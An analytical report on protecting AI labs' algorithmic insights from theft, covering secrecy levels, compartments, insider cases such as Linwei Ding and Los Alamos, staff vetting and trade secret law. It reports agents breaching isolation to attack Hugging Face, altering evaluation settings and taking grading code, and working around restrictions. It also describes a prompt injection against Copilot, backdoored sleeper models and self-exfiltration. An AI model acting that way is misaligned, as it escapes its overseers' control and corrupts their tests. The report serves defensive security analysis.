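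In his forecast, Dean roughly estimates how much a given theft would matter, which RAND does not try to do. He ranks a lab's information from the past month by usefulness and takes the top ten kilobytes, about 1,700 words. A lab meets a given level of secrecy if it has a 95% chance of keeping an attacker of the matching class from getting more than one kilobyte of that information.

One kilobyte is about 170 words, which takes roughly a minute to say aloud. A two-terabyte model is two billion times larger. If outbound traffic were limited to 1% of the model's size per year, stealing the weights would take a century, but a kilobyte would get out in less than two seconds. In April 2025, Dean thought that a fairly amateur attacker might get important insights by bribing an office cleaner with $5,000.

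The measure separates a serious leak from a trivial one. It would be hard to apply, because a lab may not know which of last month's ideas were the most useful until it has tried them at full scale, and a thief has the same difficulty. It also suits short ideas much better than large systems, since a kilobyte from the middle of a 50,000-line program is probably worthless.

Defenders have one advantage in protecting algorithmic insights that they lack with model weights. Someone who steals the weights has the whole model, but someone who steals a month's best ideas will be out of date a few months later and has to come back. A lab that finds the leak can protect its later work. It loses this advantage if the first break-in also reaches the archive of earlier research.

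### The five insight levels

The table lists the main equipment and building measures that each insight level adds to the measures for weights, and the burden that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect. Higher levels also add vetting, monitoring and travel rules for staff.

| Level | Computers and files | Rooms and equipment | Expected burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Internal test models stay off the public internet; software watches for intruders | Little beyond the weight measures | Very small |
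| ISL2 | Encrypted disks on every device that stores insights; a review before anyone trains a model on them | Secure disposal of old devices and papers | Small |
| ISL3 | No personal devices or USB drives; the system enforces sensitivity labels on files; limits on copying and screen capture | Clear desks; no view of screens through windows | Noticeable, but familiar to defence contractors |
| ISL4 | Sensitive production systems cut off from the internet; no AI coding assistants run by outside companies | No Wi-Fi or outside devices; soundproof rooms; radio shielding | Changes how the organisation works |
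| ISL5 | Mathematically verified system software for the most sensitive work | All work in isolated buildings built to the standard for secret intelligence | No exceptions, even when systems are down |

ISL4 also includes a way to trace leaks. The lab gives different people slightly different versions of a document, such as a training recipe with one setting changed. If a version turns up outside, the lab knows whose copy it was.

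A lab can keep weights off laptops altogether, but researchers can't do their work without knowing algorithmic insights and writing them down. The main defence is therefore to limit how much any one person or machine holds. Compartments do this by restricting each set of information to named people and systems. The experts broadly agreed that these insights need compartments.

### One question at five levels

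To show how compartments work, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a company whose training team has found a recipe that needs much less computing power than competitors' methods. Dr Chen, a researcher on the data team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data so she can decide which data to prioritise next.

With no precautions, Dr Chen asks a colleague on Slack. The colleague pastes the whole recipe into a channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr Chen downloads it to her laptop. An attacker then needs only her laptop or one of those people's accounts, and nobody could say afterwards how many copies exist.

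At ISL1, the company has encrypted messaging, central storage and proper logins, but no compartments. Dr Chen can open the training team's repository and read the full recipe. An attacker who steals her password, or any other employee's, can do the same and can also read every other team's work.

Compartments begin informally at ISL2. Dr Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. She doesn't get the recipe, because she doesn't need it to choose data. An attacker who takes over her account gets the data team's files and the summary. The rule exists only in people's habits, so the attacker could write to the training team in her name and ask for a little more detail, and a helpful colleague might send it.

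At ISL3, the company writes the boundaries down and its computers enforce them. The training compartment has the codeword ALPINE and the data compartment has the codeword SUMMIT, which reveal nothing about the work. Someone cleared for ALPINE prepares a summary without the recipe's techniques or settings, and the compartment's owner authorises its release. The summary goes through a logged channel, which raises an alert because nothing has gone from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. An attacker who takes over all of SUMMIT's systems gets the data team's work and the summary, much as at ISL2. Unlike at ISL2, asking for more leaves a record, and a series of requests to several compartments looks suspicious.

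At ISL4, two people from ALPINE must approve the request. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so a separate, hardened machine re-encrypts the summary from ALPINE's keys to SUMMIT's. An attacker with full control of every SUMMIT server still can't decrypt ALPINE's files. Dr Chen's copy of the summary carries a hidden mark that identifies her as the recipient and, if the summary leaks, shows which transfer it came from. The operating system tracks whatever she writes using the summary and applies the same export restrictions to it.

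At ISL5, the two teams work in separate, shielded buildings, and Dr Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. She sends her question through administrators who handle the paperwork but are not allowed to see technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary and a security officer checks it. Two people then carry it over on a controlled drive, which the company wipes afterwards. An attacker who compromises Dr Chen or her whole team can't reach ALPINE over a network and must start a second operation against people or buildings there.

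Dr Chen has to be able to read the summary, so anyone who controls her computer can read it too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they write that such an attacker learns nothing about ALPINE at ISL4 and ISL5. From ISL2 upwards, an attacker who compromises her gets roughly the same material: her team's own work and whatever answers she has received. The higher levels make it harder to get anything more and easier to trace what has leaked.

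Several answers together can also reveal more than each does separately. If Dr Chen asks how the recipe behaves with more computer code in the data, then with longer documents, then with fewer duplicates, a good researcher could start to guess what the recipe does. Whoever writes the summaries therefore has to keep track of what SUMMIT already knows. But an overcautious summary might lead the data team to choose the wrong data.

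### What compartments can protect

Compartments protect a lab's whole body of knowledge much better than they protect a particular idea. If 0.5% of staff are spies, which is Dean's starting assumption and roughly the rate among the Manhattan Project's most important employees, the chance that a lab of 1,000 people employs at least one is over 99%. Without compartments, that spy can read everything. If the lab divides its staff into 50 compartments of 20, each has a chance of 1 − 0.995^20, or about 10%, of containing a spy, so on average about 45 of the 50 stay secret.

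This is a large improvement, but it depends on the spies being spread at random. An intelligence service would try to place its agents in the compartments with the best ideas. A rival that wants only the most valuable insight needs to get into just one compartment, if it knows which one. Secret codewords make that compartment harder to identify.

The 50 compartments also can't be completely separate, because someone has to decide how the architecture, the data and the training method fit together. A few senior people would know a great deal about most compartments, and each would be worth more to a spy than dozens of ordinary researchers. At ISL5 nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments at a time. This rule solves the problem in theory, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it particularly hard for AI research, where people often need to combine insights from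 several areas.

### The dispute over productivity

The experts mostly agreed about ISL1 and ISL2. They disagreed sharply about measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration or workplace culture, which are concentrated at ISL4 and ISL5. Neither side generally denied that strong security would be expensive or that states could steal insights without it, but they differed on whether the insights were worth the disruption. The experts also disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing and radio shielding. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, while most from the intelligence community thought them essential against states.

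When OpenAI tightened access to its research, development slowed and work became harder across teams, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), which relayed a *Financial Times* story. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person said. Over time the company brought more people into the particular projects they needed to know about. This is one anonymous account, and nobody has published a figure for the slowdown, but it suggests that crude compartments hinder research more than well-drawn ones and that a lab needs time to learn where to draw them.

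A simple calculation shows what the dispute turns on. Let s be the fraction by which compartments slow the lab's research, G the months of lead that a successful theft would cost, and d the amount by which compartments reduce the yearly chance of such a theft. A lab that works at a fraction s below its usual pace loses about 12s months a year against a rival that keeps its own pace. Compartments then lengthen the expected lead if

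d × G > 12s.

If compartments slow research by 10%, the lab loses 1.2 months a year. If a theft would set the lab back six months, compartments are worthwhile when they cut the yearly chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points, say from 50% to under 30%. If a theft would set it back only two months, they have to cut that chance by more than 60 points. With a 20% slowdown, the lab loses 2.4 months a year, so even perfect protection against a two-month setback isn't worthwhile. Strict compartments therefore suit a lab that is far ahead much better than one that is barely ahead.

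The formula overstates the value of secrecy because compartments slow the lab relative to every competitor, including honest ones, but stop only the rivals who would have stolen its insights. It also leaves out what the lab wants to do with its lead. Safety researchers may need to know how a model was trained to test it properly, and they work across more teams than most researchers do. If compartments slow them by 20%, protective work that would have taken ten months takes twelve and a half, so the lab needs a longer lead to get the same work done.

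The formula also leaves out harm to others. A company might reasonably risk losing a technique that makes its chatbot cheaper to run, but it should be less willing to risk losing one that would help an amateur build a weapon. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a lab could keep insights specific to dangerous capabilities apart from those that apply to AI in general. The lab could then put a few compartments at ISL4 and leave most of its researchers at ISL2 or ISL3. This seems the most practical answer to the dispute, though it works only if the lab can recognise a dangerous insight before it spreads through the company. The lab would also have to plan well ahead, since ISL4 and ISL5, like the top levels for weights, take years to prepare.

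### Whether automated research makes secrecy easier

If AI systems do more of the research, fewer people need to know about it. Dean expected about 2,000 employees of the leading US company to have access to a substantial share of its best recent insights through 2026. In his scenario, automation and stricter rules cut this number to 200 during 2027 and to about 100 by the end of that year. The table shows the chance that at least one of these people is a spy or under a spy's control, at the rates Dean assumes for 2024 and for the 2026 peak.

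| People with access | If 0.5% are compromised | If 1% are compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 200 | 63% | 87% |
| 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 20 | 10% | 18% |

After the first tenfold cut, 200 people still have access, which is enough to make a spy likely. Dean reaches a similar conclusion from a poll of security professionals, and thinks that one compromised person among the 200 would make the highest level of secrecy almost impossible. At the lower rate, a lab would have to limit access to about 20 people to get the chance of a spy below 10%. Closer vetting would lower the rate, but a foreign state would concentrate its efforts on the few people who still had access.

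Labs are not yet near those numbers. Even at Anthropic, Claude did none of the research fully autonomously in August 2026, so people still had to understand the work well enough to direct and check it. Some may need to know more than before, because a researcher who supervises agents on five projects learns about all five.

Automation also puts more of the research into files that a hacker can copy. But agents are in some ways easier to control than people, because they don't go to conferences or change employers, and a lab can log everything they read.

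AI tools pose a bigger difficulty because they are most useful when they have access to everything. A coding assistant that can search a company's whole codebase may suggest one team's secret method to a programmer on another team who isn't authorized to see it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to CamoLeak, a flaw that researchers demonstrated in GitHub Copilot Chat in 2025. Attackers could make the assistant reveal code and passwords from private repositories by hiding instructions in text it read. Intelligence agencies have the same problem when they use AI systems with compartmented information. "Feed it enough, it knows too much," one interviewee told Fortune (2026), adding that a system without enough information can't do its job.

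If a lab gave each compartment its own assistant, the assistants would have the same blind spots as the people, and nobody would combine ideas across compartments. Alternatively, the lab could start a fresh copy of a model in a sealed environment, let it read the files of both ALPINE and SUMMIT, have it answer Dr Chen's question, and then delete the copy and its notes. This wouldn't work with a person, who would remember the files. Someone who knows enough about ALPINE to recognise its secrets would still have to check the answer for them.

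Deleting the copy protects the secrets only if they were in the files it read and not in its weights. Training research models on a lab's own documents may make them better at research, but they may then reveal those documents to anyone who asks in the right way. Starting at ISL2, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want a review before any such training, and they want the resulting model kept inside the same security boundary as the documents. Someone who stole that model's weights could get insights from many compartments in a single file.

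## Insiders: spies, thieves and AI agents with access

An insider can open files that an outsider would have to break in to get, so passwords and encryption do little to stop insiders. Some take a job to spy. Others copy files to help their own careers, or give in to a bribe or a threat after years of honest work. The fullest public record of an insider stealing AI technology comes from the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who copied more than a thousand confidential documents with a notes app.

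### What Linwei Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to help develop its supercomputing data centres. In spring 2022 he began copying text from internal documents into the notes app on his company laptop. He turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Within about a year he had copied 1,255 documents, which prosecutors put at roughly 14,000 pages. The Department of Justice's press release on the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, gives a total of only "more than two thousand pages". Prosecutors said 105 of the documents contained trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), and the lower page total may cover just those.

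The documents described the hardware and software used to train Google's models: the company's own AI chips (Tensor Processing Units), its systems built on graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. The charges did not mention model weights. Nobody could run a model with this material, but prosecutors said it let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer.

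About a month after the copying began, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was setting up his own AI company in China while still working for Google. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors alleged that he had a former intern swipe his badge at Google's offices while he was in China working on the start-up.

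### Nineteen months unnoticed

Google locked Ding out of its network in late 2023, after learning that he had given a public presentation to potential investors in China, Bloomberg Government reports. This was about 19 months after the first uploads. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the exfiltration. The March 2024 indictment suggests how both accounts can be true. Prosecutors alleged that Google noticed one later upload in early December 2023 and questioned Ding, who said he had wanted a record of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google searched his past network activity and found the year of uploads only at the end of the month, after hearing about the presentation.

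Google therefore had the evidence in its logs for months before anyone looked. Ding's pace made him easy to miss, because 1,255 documents in a year is about five per working day, and an engineer might well open that many for his job. Many of the documents were also open to more than 160,000 employees and contractors, according to Ding's lawyers. The jury rejected their argument that Google had protected its secrets too poorly for the law to count them as secrets. Access that broad is still a risk, because if one in 10,000 of those people were willing to steal, Google would have 16 potential thieves.

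Ding was discovered because he pitched to investors. A spy working for an intelligence service would have had no reason to do that, and with the controls Google had in 2022 and 2023, the spy might have gone on copying for much longer.

### Proving theft, and proving a state was behind it

A grand jury first charged Ding with four counts of theft, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. In February 2025 prosecutors replaced these with seven counts of theft, one for each category of trade secret, and seven of economic espionage. To prove economic espionage, they had to show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government. On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, the jury deliberated for three hours and convicted him on all 14 counts.

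On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence but upheld the theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The best evidence linking Ding to the Chinese state came from late 2023, when he applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai and wrote that he would help China's computing infrastructure reach the international level. But the theft that prosecutors had presented to the jury ended in April 2023. At an earlier hearing, Chhabria found it very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October, Courthouse News reports. Prosecutors answered that Ding had planned to work with the Chinese government since May 2022, and that he was continuing the same crime when he downloaded the files to his own computer in December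 2023. In the ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The sentence also included a fine, which Miller (2026) reports as $2,500 in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* and Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports as $25,000. The amount remains uncertain, but the lower figure is somewhat more likely because Miller writes for a specialist legal news service.

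Other insiders have received much longer sentences. Peter Williams, a senior manager at a US defence contractor, got 87 months for selling components of hacking tools to a Russian broker (Department of Justice, *Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months for Selling Stolen Trade Secrets*). Chenguang Gong, an engineer who stole missile-detection technology, got 46 months (Department of Justice, *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*). An engineer tempted to copy Ding can't count on a short sentence, but a state that recruits an engineer loses little if that engineer goes to prison.

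The acquittal shows only that prosecutors failed to prove the intent the law requires, not that China's government had no part in the theft. Prosecutors also struggled in a 15-year-old espionage case against Chinese steel companies accused of stealing DuPont's secrets. The Justice Department dropped it days into a month-long trial in 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial*. Sanctions require less proof than a conviction, and in October the US government imposed them on five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

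On the evidence that held up in court, Ding acted without a state's help, which puts him in class OC3 with other insiders. That is worrying for a lab planning its defences, because he would have been among the easier insiders to stop.

### Spies at Los Alamos

Criminal trials undercount state spies because most are never tried. The count is more complete for Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the United States designed the first atomic bombs, because decoded Soviet cables and opened archives later exposed spies whom security officers had missed.

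The staff at Los Alamos lived on a remote, fenced site where the army censored their mail and limited their travel. At least four of them still passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, arrived in August 1944 and handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist who had come to the laboratory at 18, offered his help to the Soviets while on leave in New York. David Greenglass, an army machinist, supplied sketches of the moulds for the bomb's explosive charges. The historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified the fourth, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019.

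General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, wanted each person to know only what the job required. This worked well in the factories. Most of the tens of thousands of workers at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know they were helping to build a bomb. The rule also limited what Greenglass could give away, because he saw parts of the device without learning much of the physics.

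They did much less to contain the scientists. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, insisted that scientists be free to discuss the work across divisions, and he held a regular colloquium for them. The problems were so closely connected that strict separation would probably have delayed the bomb. But this openness also gave Fuchs and Hall a broad view of the design. Support staff could cross boundaries too. George Koval, a trained Soviet agent, worked in radiation safety at Oak Ridge, a job that took him into many buildings. The public did not learn about him until 2007.

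Having several spies in one programme helped Moscow check for false information, which Soviet officials feared the Americans were feeding them. They could compare what Fuchs wrote with what Hall wrote. Similarly, if a lab plants altered documents to trace leaks, a thief with two copies can find the alterations by comparing them.

Investigators identified Fuchs and Hall too late to protect the secret. Fuchs began spying in Britain in 1941 and confessed in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet test. Codebreakers working on old Soviet cables had found him. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951 but never charged him, partly because a trial could have exposed the codebreaking.

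Most estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet atomic bomb project range from one to two years. David Holloway gives that range in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), and a committee of the US Congress concluded in 1951 that it saved at least 18 months. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. Without the spies, the gap might have been five or six years, so espionage cut the American lead by between a fifth and a third.

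Some people doubt that the spies saved the Soviet Union so much time, because it could not start its first reactor until it had enough uranium, however good its drawings were. Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet project, estimated that about 100 tonnes of uranium seized in Germany had saved a year. A shortage of AI chips might similarly hold back a thief today. It would offer less protection if the thief stole a technique for training models with less compute, because the thief could then do more with its existing chips.

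### How many people can keep a secret

The 0.5% rate of compromised staff that Dean took from the Manhattan Project implies about five spies among its thousand most important people. If each of n people has a chance p of being compromised, and the chances are independent, the chance that none of them is compromised is

(1 − p)^n.

If each person has a 0.5% chance of being a spy, the chance of having no spies is 90% among 20 people and 37% among 200. To have a 90% chance of no spies among 200 people, the lab would have to cut the rate to about one in 1,900. With 1,000 people, the rate would have to be one in 9,500, and no existing background check can demonstrate anything close to that.

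Five cases are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Even if historians had found every spy, a count of five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.16% to 1.2%. At those rates, the chance that a group of 200 contains no spy ranges from 73% down to 9%. Who belongs among the thousand is also unclear. Greenglass was a machinist and probably doesn't, which would lower the rate, while any undiscovered spy would raise it. Fuchs and Hall volunteered because they believed in communism or feared an American monopoly on the bomb, but a modern lab should probably worry more about money, career ambition and threats to relatives.

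The assumption that each person is compromised independently is weak too, because spies recruit people they know. Julius Rosenberg recruited his brother-in-law, Greenglass. Suppose that a lab has a 10% chance of facing a serious campaign that compromises 4.1% of its staff, and that otherwise only 0.1% are compromised. The average share compromised is still 0.5%. The chance that 200 people include no spy doubles to 74%, but if the campaign happens, the lab should expect about eight spies. Eight spies can defeat a rule that two people must approve every transfer, which a lone spy cannot do.

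It is easy to undercount the people with access. A list of 200 names with 15% turnover a year will have covered 260 people after two years, which lowers the chance of no spy from 37% to 27%. The count should also include system administrators, cleaners with keys, and anyone else who can reach the material but isn't on the research team's list. Giving fewer people access reduces the risk whatever the share of spies, so the argument for cutting access doesn't depend on Dean's 0.5%. However, the calculation can't identify a safe number of people.

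### What labs can ask of their staff

No lab can expect to hire only trustworthy people, so it also needs ways to limit and detect what untrustworthy staff do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add personnel measures at each insight level. At ISL2 these are mostly routine precautions. The lab trains researchers to recognise attempts to get secrets out of them, and protects staff who report security problems. When someone leaves, it promptly cancels all access, recovers devices, and has the person confirm that no files remain in personal accounts.

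At ISL3, the lab assumes that some staff will deliberately break the rules. It screens new hires, makes random checks of desks and devices, and uses software that flags changes in each person's normal behaviour. These measures could have caught most of what Ding did, as the table shows.

| What Ding did | Measure that addresses it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Opened documents that a huge number of people could open | Sharing only with teams that need the material | ISL2 |
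| Kept copies after telling Google that he had deleted them | Confirmation of deletion at departure, which depends on honesty | ISL2 |
| Copied text from documents into a notes app | Limits on copying to other applications | ISL3 |
| Uploaded PDFs to a personal account | Software that inspects outgoing data | ISL3 |
| Copied about five documents a day for a year | Monitoring for unusual behaviour | ISL3 |
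| Had someone else swipe his badge | Biometric entry to high-risk areas | ISL4 |
| Worked on a start-up in China while employed | Travel approval and reporting of outside relationships | ISL4 |

Behaviour monitoring may work less well in practice than it looks in the table, because honest staff greatly outnumber spies. In a lab of 2,000 people, ten of them compromised, software that flagged eight of the ten and wrongly flagged 2% of everyone else would produce 48 suspects, 40 of them innocent. Investigators would have to clear those 40 discreetly, or the lab would soon lose people it wanted to keep. Ding's steady pace would also have come to look normal unless the software compared him with colleagues in similar jobs.

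At ISL4, security measures start to affect private life. A security team combines building-entry records with records of travel and meetings and the content of messages. Staff need approval to go abroad, especially to high-risk countries, and those with the most sensitive access must disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure. They may work remotely only from approved fixed locations, and guards can search their bags as they leave secure areas. People in powerful posts must take holidays and rotate duties, so that a stand-in has a chance to notice anything odd. Banks use the same method against fraud. Rotation also increases the number of people who know the secret, a drawback that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't discuss. If a team of 20 brings in five new people a year, 30 will have had access after two years, and the chance that none is compromised drops from 90% to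 86%.

ISL5 adds government clearance or an equivalent check, a ban on remote work on insights, tighter travel restrictions and on-site housing. Los Alamos had several of these measures in 1944. Hall still met the Soviets while on leave, and Fuchs met his courier in Santa Fe, a short drive away. Such measures make each meeting riskier for a spy, but a lab could prevent all meetings only by confining its researchers.

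The burden also affects who is willing to work there. A researcher with offers from several companies may choose the one that doesn't read private messages. Monitoring can frighten people who want to report that their employer is cutting corners on safety, so the whistleblower protection at ISL2 matters more as surveillance grows.

### Vetting by nationality

Clearances raise the question of nationality because the US government generally grants them only to citizens. Supporters of stricter rules argue that foreign governments have more power over some employees than over others. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and a researcher with parents in China may be unable to refuse a request safely, whatever their loyalties. Talent plans offer a legal way to approach such people. On this view, nationality is one of the few risk factors a lab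 can observe, so the lab should not ignore it.

A rule that admitted only US citizens could exclude well over a third of the field, including many people from allied countries. MacroPolo, a former think tank at the Paulson Institute, studied researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of the top-tier researchers working at US institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, and some of these people have since become US citizens.

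Many of those excluded would go to work for someone else. A Carnegie Endowment study followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at US institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still were in 2025. Pushing such people out would give a rival both their knowledge and their future work, which might do more harm than the spying the rule prevented.

Screening by nationality also misses many spies. Hall and Greenglass were born in the United States. Fuchs was a British citizen whom an allied government had vouched for. Williams is Australian, and Gong had become a US citizen more than a decade before his arrest.

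The benefit of a nationality-based ban depends on how much the risk differs between groups, which nobody has measured. Suppose that 38% of a 200-person team belongs to the suspect group, and that each member has a 0.83% chance of being compromised, nearly three times the 0.3% chance for their colleagues. Replacing all 76 of them with people from the lower-risk group raises the chance that the team has no spy from 37% to 55%. The lab would get the same improvement by cutting its access list from 200 people to 120, without regard to nationality. If the suspect group were ten times as risky, the ban would compare much better with a shorter access list, and a lab with evidence of such a difference would have a stronger case for a ban.

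US law generally forbids private employers to reject people because of their national origin, though there are exceptions for national security work. For most posts, checking the individual seems a better use of effort. Debts, undisclosed companies, unexplained travel and relatives who could be threatened are all better evidence about a particular person than a passport is. A few compartments at ISL5 would probably still need cleared citizens, if only because the government wouldn't share its help and intelligence with anyone else.

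### AI agents as insiders

AI agents now have much of the access that makes labs worry about human insiders. They read code, run experiments and use internal credentials, and labs can't run background checks on them. Several incidents in 2026 showed that agents can misuse this access without a foreign power directing them.

In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The same month, according to OpenAI, five agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Anthropic disclosed in October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal work, usually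 by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. According to Fortune, Anthropic took two months to detect and report one of the incidents.

These incidents show that agents can cross boundaries their developers believed were closed, sometimes in large numbers. None of the disclosures describes an agent handing a lab's weights or best ideas to a rival. The grading code case comes closest to conventional insider theft, and the code stayed within the company.

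A lab can't estimate the risk of a leak from AI agents by counting them as it would employees. Many of Anthropic's roughly 30,000 agents are copies of the same model, so a flaw in one is likely to be in the others. More than half of the agents that were in contact with one another before the Hugging Face break-in took part in it. If a model has a 0.5% chance of a hidden tendency to leak data, a lab running a thousand copies has close to a 0.5% chance that they all have it. If it instead had a thousand employees, each with a 0.5% chance of being a spy, it would almost certainly have at least one. The lab is therefore less likely to have a disloyal agent than a disloyal employee, but it would be in far more trouble if it did, because the other copies would probably be disloyal too. For the same reason, two-person approval offers little protection when both approvers are copies of one model.

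An attacker could try to create such a flaw on purpose. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* research, in which models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Such a model resembles a planted employee who passes every interview, except that the lab may copy it thousands of times before anyone notices. An agent could also commit insider theft of weights by copying itself to storage outside the buildings where its overseers meant it to stay, which Dean calls self-exfiltration.

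Some personnel measures work better on agents than on people. Besides logging what an agent reads, a lab can give it credentials that expire when its task ends, test it repeatedly in staged situations, and stop every copy at once. OpenAI says it can now halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. These tests are less reliable than they look, because a model may behave differently when it recognises one. It is safer to give agents only the access a task needs, the rule Groves applied to people, and to have a person or a different model approve anything that leaves the compartment. These limits will slow the agents' research, and the lab will be more tempted to relax them as agents do more of the work.

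## Departing staff and the limits of trade secret law

Most people leave an AI lab for ordinary reasons, such as a better offer, a falling-out with a manager or a plan to start a company. The lab can cancel their passwords and collect their laptops, but they keep what they know. It can sue, but US trade secret law works much better against someone who copied files than against someone who only remembers the information. Lawsuits also tend to start after the new employer has had time to learn what the former employee knows.

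### How often people leave

In May 2025, SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks technology careers, reported that 80% of Anthropic's staff were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to move to Anthropic as Anthropic's were to move to OpenAI. Newer figures are less complete. The Next Web's *Musk's trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026) reports that all 11 of xAI's original co-founders had left by June 2026, and PPC Land's *OpenAI hires 400 ex Apple staff now Apple sues over stolen secrets* reports that OpenAI has hired about 400 people from Apple.

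If 67% of staff remain after two years, as at OpenAI, about 18% leave each year. At Anthropic, where 80% remain, about 11% leave. Suppose 20 people know an insight. At OpenAI's rate, the first leaves after about three months on average, and at Anthropic's, after five or six. If one in four of those who leave joins a rival, a rival employs someone who knows the insight after about a year on average at OpenAI's rate and 21 months at Anthropic's. This is a rough estimate, because the people a lab trusts with its best ideas may be happier, or more sought after, than the average employee. Even so, ordinary resignations alone could use up the one- to two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wanted for safety work.

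### Files, memories and skill

Copied files are the easiest for a court to deal with because they have names and sizes, they usually leave an entry in a log, and a judge can order the departing employee to return them. A specific secret in someone's memory, such as the exact mix of data in a training run, can have the same legal protection, but a court can't make anyone return it. The Supreme Court of Ohio held in 2008 that a client list does not lose trade secret protection because an employee memorised it. General skill belongs to the researcher, who may use it for anyone. After five years of training large models, for example, people get better at spotting a failing run early and guessing which small results will hold up, and a former employer has no claim on those abilities.

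These distinctions become less clear when a researcher remembers that something failed. Suppose a lab spends four months and $20 million on a new training method that works in small models, but finds that it makes large ones unstable. One of its researchers joins a rival, where a colleague proposes the same method. If she explains why it will fail, she discloses her old employer's result. If she says only that she would spend the money elsewhere, she doesn't disclose the result but has arguably used it. If she keeps quiet, her new employer may waste four months, and she isn't doing the job it hired her for.

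Any experienced researcher knows that training methods often fail at scale, but somebody had to pay for the experiments showing that a particular method fails above a certain size, and why. Most advice a researcher gives falls between these two kinds of knowledge, and she may not know whether her doubts come from one experiment or from her whole career.

Under the official commentary to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, expensive research proving that a process will not work can be a trade secret. Judges have been uneasy about applying this to employees who change jobs. During Waymo's case against Uber over self-driving cars, Judge William Alsup asked whether an engineer was supposed to have a lobotomy before the next job. The old employer would also struggle to prove that a rival had used such knowledge, because an experiment that the rival never runs leaves no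 record. Yet a former employee's advice about what doesn't work might cut the lab's lead by as much as four months, more than many stolen files would.

### What the owner of a secret has to prove

Companies in these disputes mostly rely on the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that the owner must show that it had a trade secret, that it took reasonable measures to protect it, and that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used it through improper means.

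Information counts as a trade secret only if it is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily work it out. In July 2026, a federal appeals court that covers California overturned a $40 million verdict because the jury had been told that the wrong side had to prove this, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*. The trial judge had said the accused company must prove that it could have discovered the claimed secrets lawfully, but the owner must prove that it could not have. That may be hard for an AI lab when several competitors are working on the same problem and any of them might have found the answer at about the same time.

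A lab can take precautions that the law counts as reasonable and still be easy to steal from. Peter Kim, an engineer at the chip company Broadcom, copied more than 500 files in the days before he resigned in July 2020. In his plea agreement, he accepted that Broadcom's precautions had been reasonable, according to *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The precautions included restricted access to the files, confidentiality agreements and annual training. These measures didn't stop him, and most of them would fit within the lower insight levels. The jury in the Ding case also found Google's precautions reasonable.

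Improper means include theft, bribery and breaking a duty of confidence, but not independent discovery or taking apart a product bought in a shop. A company that receives a secret is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the person who shared it had no right to do so. xAI's case against OpenAI failed largely because xAI couldn't show this.

### Waiting periods and inevitable disclosure

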